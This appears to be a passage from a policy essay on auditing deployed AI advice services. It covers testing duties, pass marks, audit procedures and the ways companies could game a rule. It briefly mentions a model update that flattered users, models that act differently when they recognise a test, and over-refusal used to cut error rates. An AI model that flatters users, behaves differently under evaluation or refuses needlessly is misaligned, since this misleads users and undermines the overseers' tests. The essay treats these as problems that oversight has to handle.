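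The article recommends a full assessment for updates that add abilities or reach new platforms, and a lighter one or none for minor improvements. But it is hard to know in advance which updates are minor. The article's own main example is a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter its users, even praising someone who had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI had to reverse the update. A short test of every update would be safer than relying on the developer's description.

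### Who should do what

The deployer should test the finished service, because only the deployer knows its instructions, filters and router. The provider should run one set of tests for all deployers, covering the underlying model and each compressed version it publishes. It should also give deployers the results and warn them before an update. As explained earlier, a rule that put every duty on the deployer could backfire.

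The company that hosts a model on its servers is often neither the model's developer nor the company behind the app. The host knows which version is running and when it changed, and should keep a record of both. It should also let customers stay on a tested version for a fixed period and be able to switch off a faulty one. A device maker that builds a model into a phone also controls the updates, so it should take on the host's duties and test the phone's own features.

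Ansari reviews 20 ways to monitor, verify and control running models, 15 of which already have some commercial technology behind them. That is encouraging, but they work mainly when the deployer cooperates. One of the threats Ansari lists is a deployer that lies about which model it runs, so a regulator can't rely on the deployer's paperwork alone.

Monitoring every conversation would also invade people's privacy. A company running an advice service can learn most of what it needs from complaints and a small random sample of requests with names removed.

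### Copies that nobody can count or recall

The provider of an open-weight model may not know who runs it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* suggests asking websites that distribute models to report downloads, and companies that host models to report queries or users. Röttger and colleagues are right that downloads shouldn't decide a model's legal status, but a regulator can still use download counts to choose which models to look at first.

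Not knowing how many copies of a model exist matters less if the duty falls on whoever provides a service built on it. Anyone who builds a public advice app on a downloaded model is a deployer and can test the app without that number. The duty doesn't cover a person who runs a copy at home, which seems reasonable when that person takes most of the risk. It also doesn't stop fraudsters, who wouldn't comply with it.

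Since the provider can't recall a copy, it should do more before release. It should publish test results and a digital fingerprint for each compressed version, so that deployers can confirm which one they have, and keep a public list of known faults. Fine-tuning can remove safeguards inside the model, but Ansari notes that controls outside it, such as a platform's own filter, can survive.

Models on phones and laptops are easier to repair, because the maker can usually send updates. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard from China's State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration, requires providers to fix security faults promptly, for example by sending patches, and to repeatedly remind people who haven't installed a major update for a long time. It also requires the device to check the model's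 output with tools such as keyword lists, and to keep safety logs that someone can upload or export.

Keyword lists wouldn't catch a wrong benefit deadline, and uploaded logs could expose private conversations. The update duties are more useful, though some devices will always update late. If 5 per cent of 140 million devices had not updated a month after a repair, 7 million would still run the faulty version. For a serious fault, the maker should also be able to turn the feature off remotely, which would work on any device that connects to the internet.

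### Spending more on tests where more is at stake

Good tests cost money, so *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) proposes tiered testing. Every general-purpose model would first get a cheap test of its general abilities and be checked for signs of manipulation or loss of control. Only models that exceeded a capability threshold, showed warning signs or were meant for high-risk uses would go on to the expensive safety tests.

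Vanschoren would exempt most weaker models, except in high-risk uses, because their limited abilities probably prevent them from doing large-scale harm. This reasoning holds for cyberattacks but not for wrong advice, where a weaker model may do more harm. The exception for high-risk uses is therefore the important part for smaller models. Vanschoren also points out that many models fail more than 10 per cent of the time on AILuminate, a public safety benchmark, so even simple tests can find problems.

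For advice services, the first tier could depend on the subject and the second on the number of high-stakes questions:

| Service | Test | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gives no high-stakes advice | None | $0 |
| Gives high-stakes advice, up to 10,000 such questions a month | 300 questions, once a year | $400 |
| Gives high-stakes advice, more than 10,000 such questions a month | 2,000 questions, every three months | $4,000 each time |

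The $400 pays for ten hours of grading at $40 an hour, with each answer taking two minutes. The small firm, which handles 10,000 requests a month in total, saves $180 a month by using the smaller model, so the grading uses up a little over two months of those savings.

The full test costs about $1,300 a month. If an average failure on a benefit question does $500 of harm, a test that prevented a one-percentage-point rise in the failure rate would pay for itself at about 270 high-stakes questions a month. If only one test in ten prevented such a rise, the break-even point would be about 2,700 questions a month. A threshold of 10,000 leaves some margin for error.

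### A sample requirement

A requirement for the illustrative advice assistant could read as follows:

1. This rule applies to any service that receives more than 10,000 high-stakes questions a month. A question is high-stakes if a wrong answer could cost someone $500 or more, or endanger their health.
2. Before it changes its model, and every three months, the deployer must have an independent auditor test the service on 2,000 high-stakes questions that neither the deployer nor the provider has seen.
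3. The service passes if it gives no more than 29 wrong answers and no more than 83 needless refusals.
4. For each language that makes up at least 5 per cent of requests, the auditor must test a further 200 questions. The service must give no more than 6 wrong answers in each language.
5. Before any other update, the deployer must test 300 questions and stop the update if more than 6 answers are wrong.
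6. The deployer must publish every result, including failed attempts.
7. If the service fails, the deployer must move high-stakes questions to a version that has passed within 24 hours, or stop answering them.

The limit of 29 wrong answers comes from a maximum error rate of 2 per cent. A service with exactly that rate would give 40 wrong answers in 2,000 on average and would have only about a 4 per cent chance of giving 29 or fewer, so passing is good evidence that the true rate is below 2 per cent. The limit for needless refusals follows in the same way from a maximum rate of 5 per cent, and the limit for each language from about 6 per cent.

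By the 3 ÷ *n* rule, a much smaller test of 150 questions without a single failure would also show a failure rate below 2 per cent. But a service that failed 1 per cent of the time would pass that test only 22 per cent of the time. With 2,000 questions, it would pass about 98 per cent of the time. A stricter pass mark of 1 per cent would need about 4,000 questions to give a service with a true failure rate of 0.5 per cent the same chance of passing.

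In the example, the smaller model fails on 2 per cent of requests and the frontier model on 1 per cent. The company would almost certainly fail the check if it used the smaller model for everything. It could pass by sending benefit questions to the frontier model, which would cost about $12,000 more a month. If its software missed one in ten of these questions, the failure rate would be 1.1 per cent and the chance of staying within the limit would be about 94 per cent. If the software missed six in ten, the chance would fall to about a third.

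The rule sets no pass mark for questions about batteries, because improving those answers would take more resources than the improvement is worth. It also uses a fixed limit instead of a comparison with the old model, so a company can't make its new model look good by comparing it with a weak one.

The Chinese standard also sets a pass mark of 90 per cent. Providers must prepare at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk and update them at least once a month. Two further sets of at least 500 questions each cover what a service must refuse to answer and what it must not refuse. The pass mark isn't directly comparable with a failure rate on ordinary requests, because the questions target risky subjects.

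A large test set can still include too few questions on a particular risk. The standard treats seriously inaccurate answers as a risk for medical and financial information services, but requires as few as 20 questions on it. A service that answered all 20 correctly could still fail about 14 per cent of the time.

### How an auditor checks it

The auditor's work starts with finding the questions:

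1. The auditor takes a random sample of 600,000 recent requests, with personal details removed. At one in 300, these should include about 2,000 high-stakes questions.
2. A cheap model that the company doesn't control picks out the likely ones, for about $1,200, and people check its choices.
3. The auditor rewrites the questions so that nobody can recognise them, and sends them through ordinary accounts over several weeks.
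4. People grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them. The auditor mixes in 100 answers that it already knows are wrong, to measure how many the graders miss.
5. The auditor compares the dates with the host's record of versions, to confirm that the model didn't change during the test.

Without the first two steps, the auditor might use only the questions that the company's own software had labelled high-stakes. The test would then leave out the high-stakes questions that the software had missed, which are the ones that went to the weaker model.

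The auditor should use ordinary accounts because a company that recognised the auditor could send its questions to a better model. The model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes testing before release less reliable. Test questions are much harder to recognise when they come from real users and arrive among normal traffic. Before a switch, they can't be mixed with live traffic, so the auditor should repeat the test soon afterwards.

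Graders who missed half of the wrong answers would usually let the smaller model pass. The auditor would detect this because the graders would also miss about 50 of the 100 planted answers. The auditor should then discard the grades and restart the grading with better instructions.

### How a company could game it

If a law applied only to models with more than 5 million users, the advice company could avoid it by serving three slightly different versions to 3.3 million people each. The regulator should therefore add together the users of all versions that come from the same pretraining run. The sample rule counts questions to the whole service, so splitting the model wouldn't avoid it, but the rule should also add together questions to all apps that belong to the same company.

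A company could also split one large change into many small ones. Ten updates that each raised the failure rate by 0.1 percentage points would take it from 1 to 2 per cent, and no short test could detect any single step. An update that raised the rate to 5 per cent would fail the 300-question test more than 99 times in 100, but one that raised it to 2 per cent would pass about 60 per cent of the time. The full test, run every three months, would catch most of what the short one missed, because its limit stays the same however many updates came before.

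**Tuning to the test.** A company could train its model on old test questions, or on new ones if they leaked. AILuminate mixes public and private questions to make this harder. An auditor can also include some old questions in the test. If the service does much better on the old questions than on the new ones, the company probably tuned the model to them.

A simpler trick is to repeat the test until the service passes. A service that fails exactly 2 per cent of the time has about a 4 per cent chance of staying within the limit on a single attempt, but about a 35 per cent chance of staying within it at least once in ten. Publishing every attempt makes this visible. The regulator should also require evidence of a real change to the service before allowing another attempt.

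**Refusing too much.** If the smaller model refused half of all benefit questions at random, its rate of wrong answers would fall from 2 to 1 per cent. It would then usually stay within the limit on wrong answers, despite being less useful and no more accurate. But it would also give about 1,000 needless refusals in the test, and the rule allows 83. With refusals held to 5 per cent, refusing at random would lower the rate only to 1.9 per cent. A company could still lower the rate further by refusing the questions its model was most likely to get wrong, but that would help users too, as long as the assistant told them where to find an answer.
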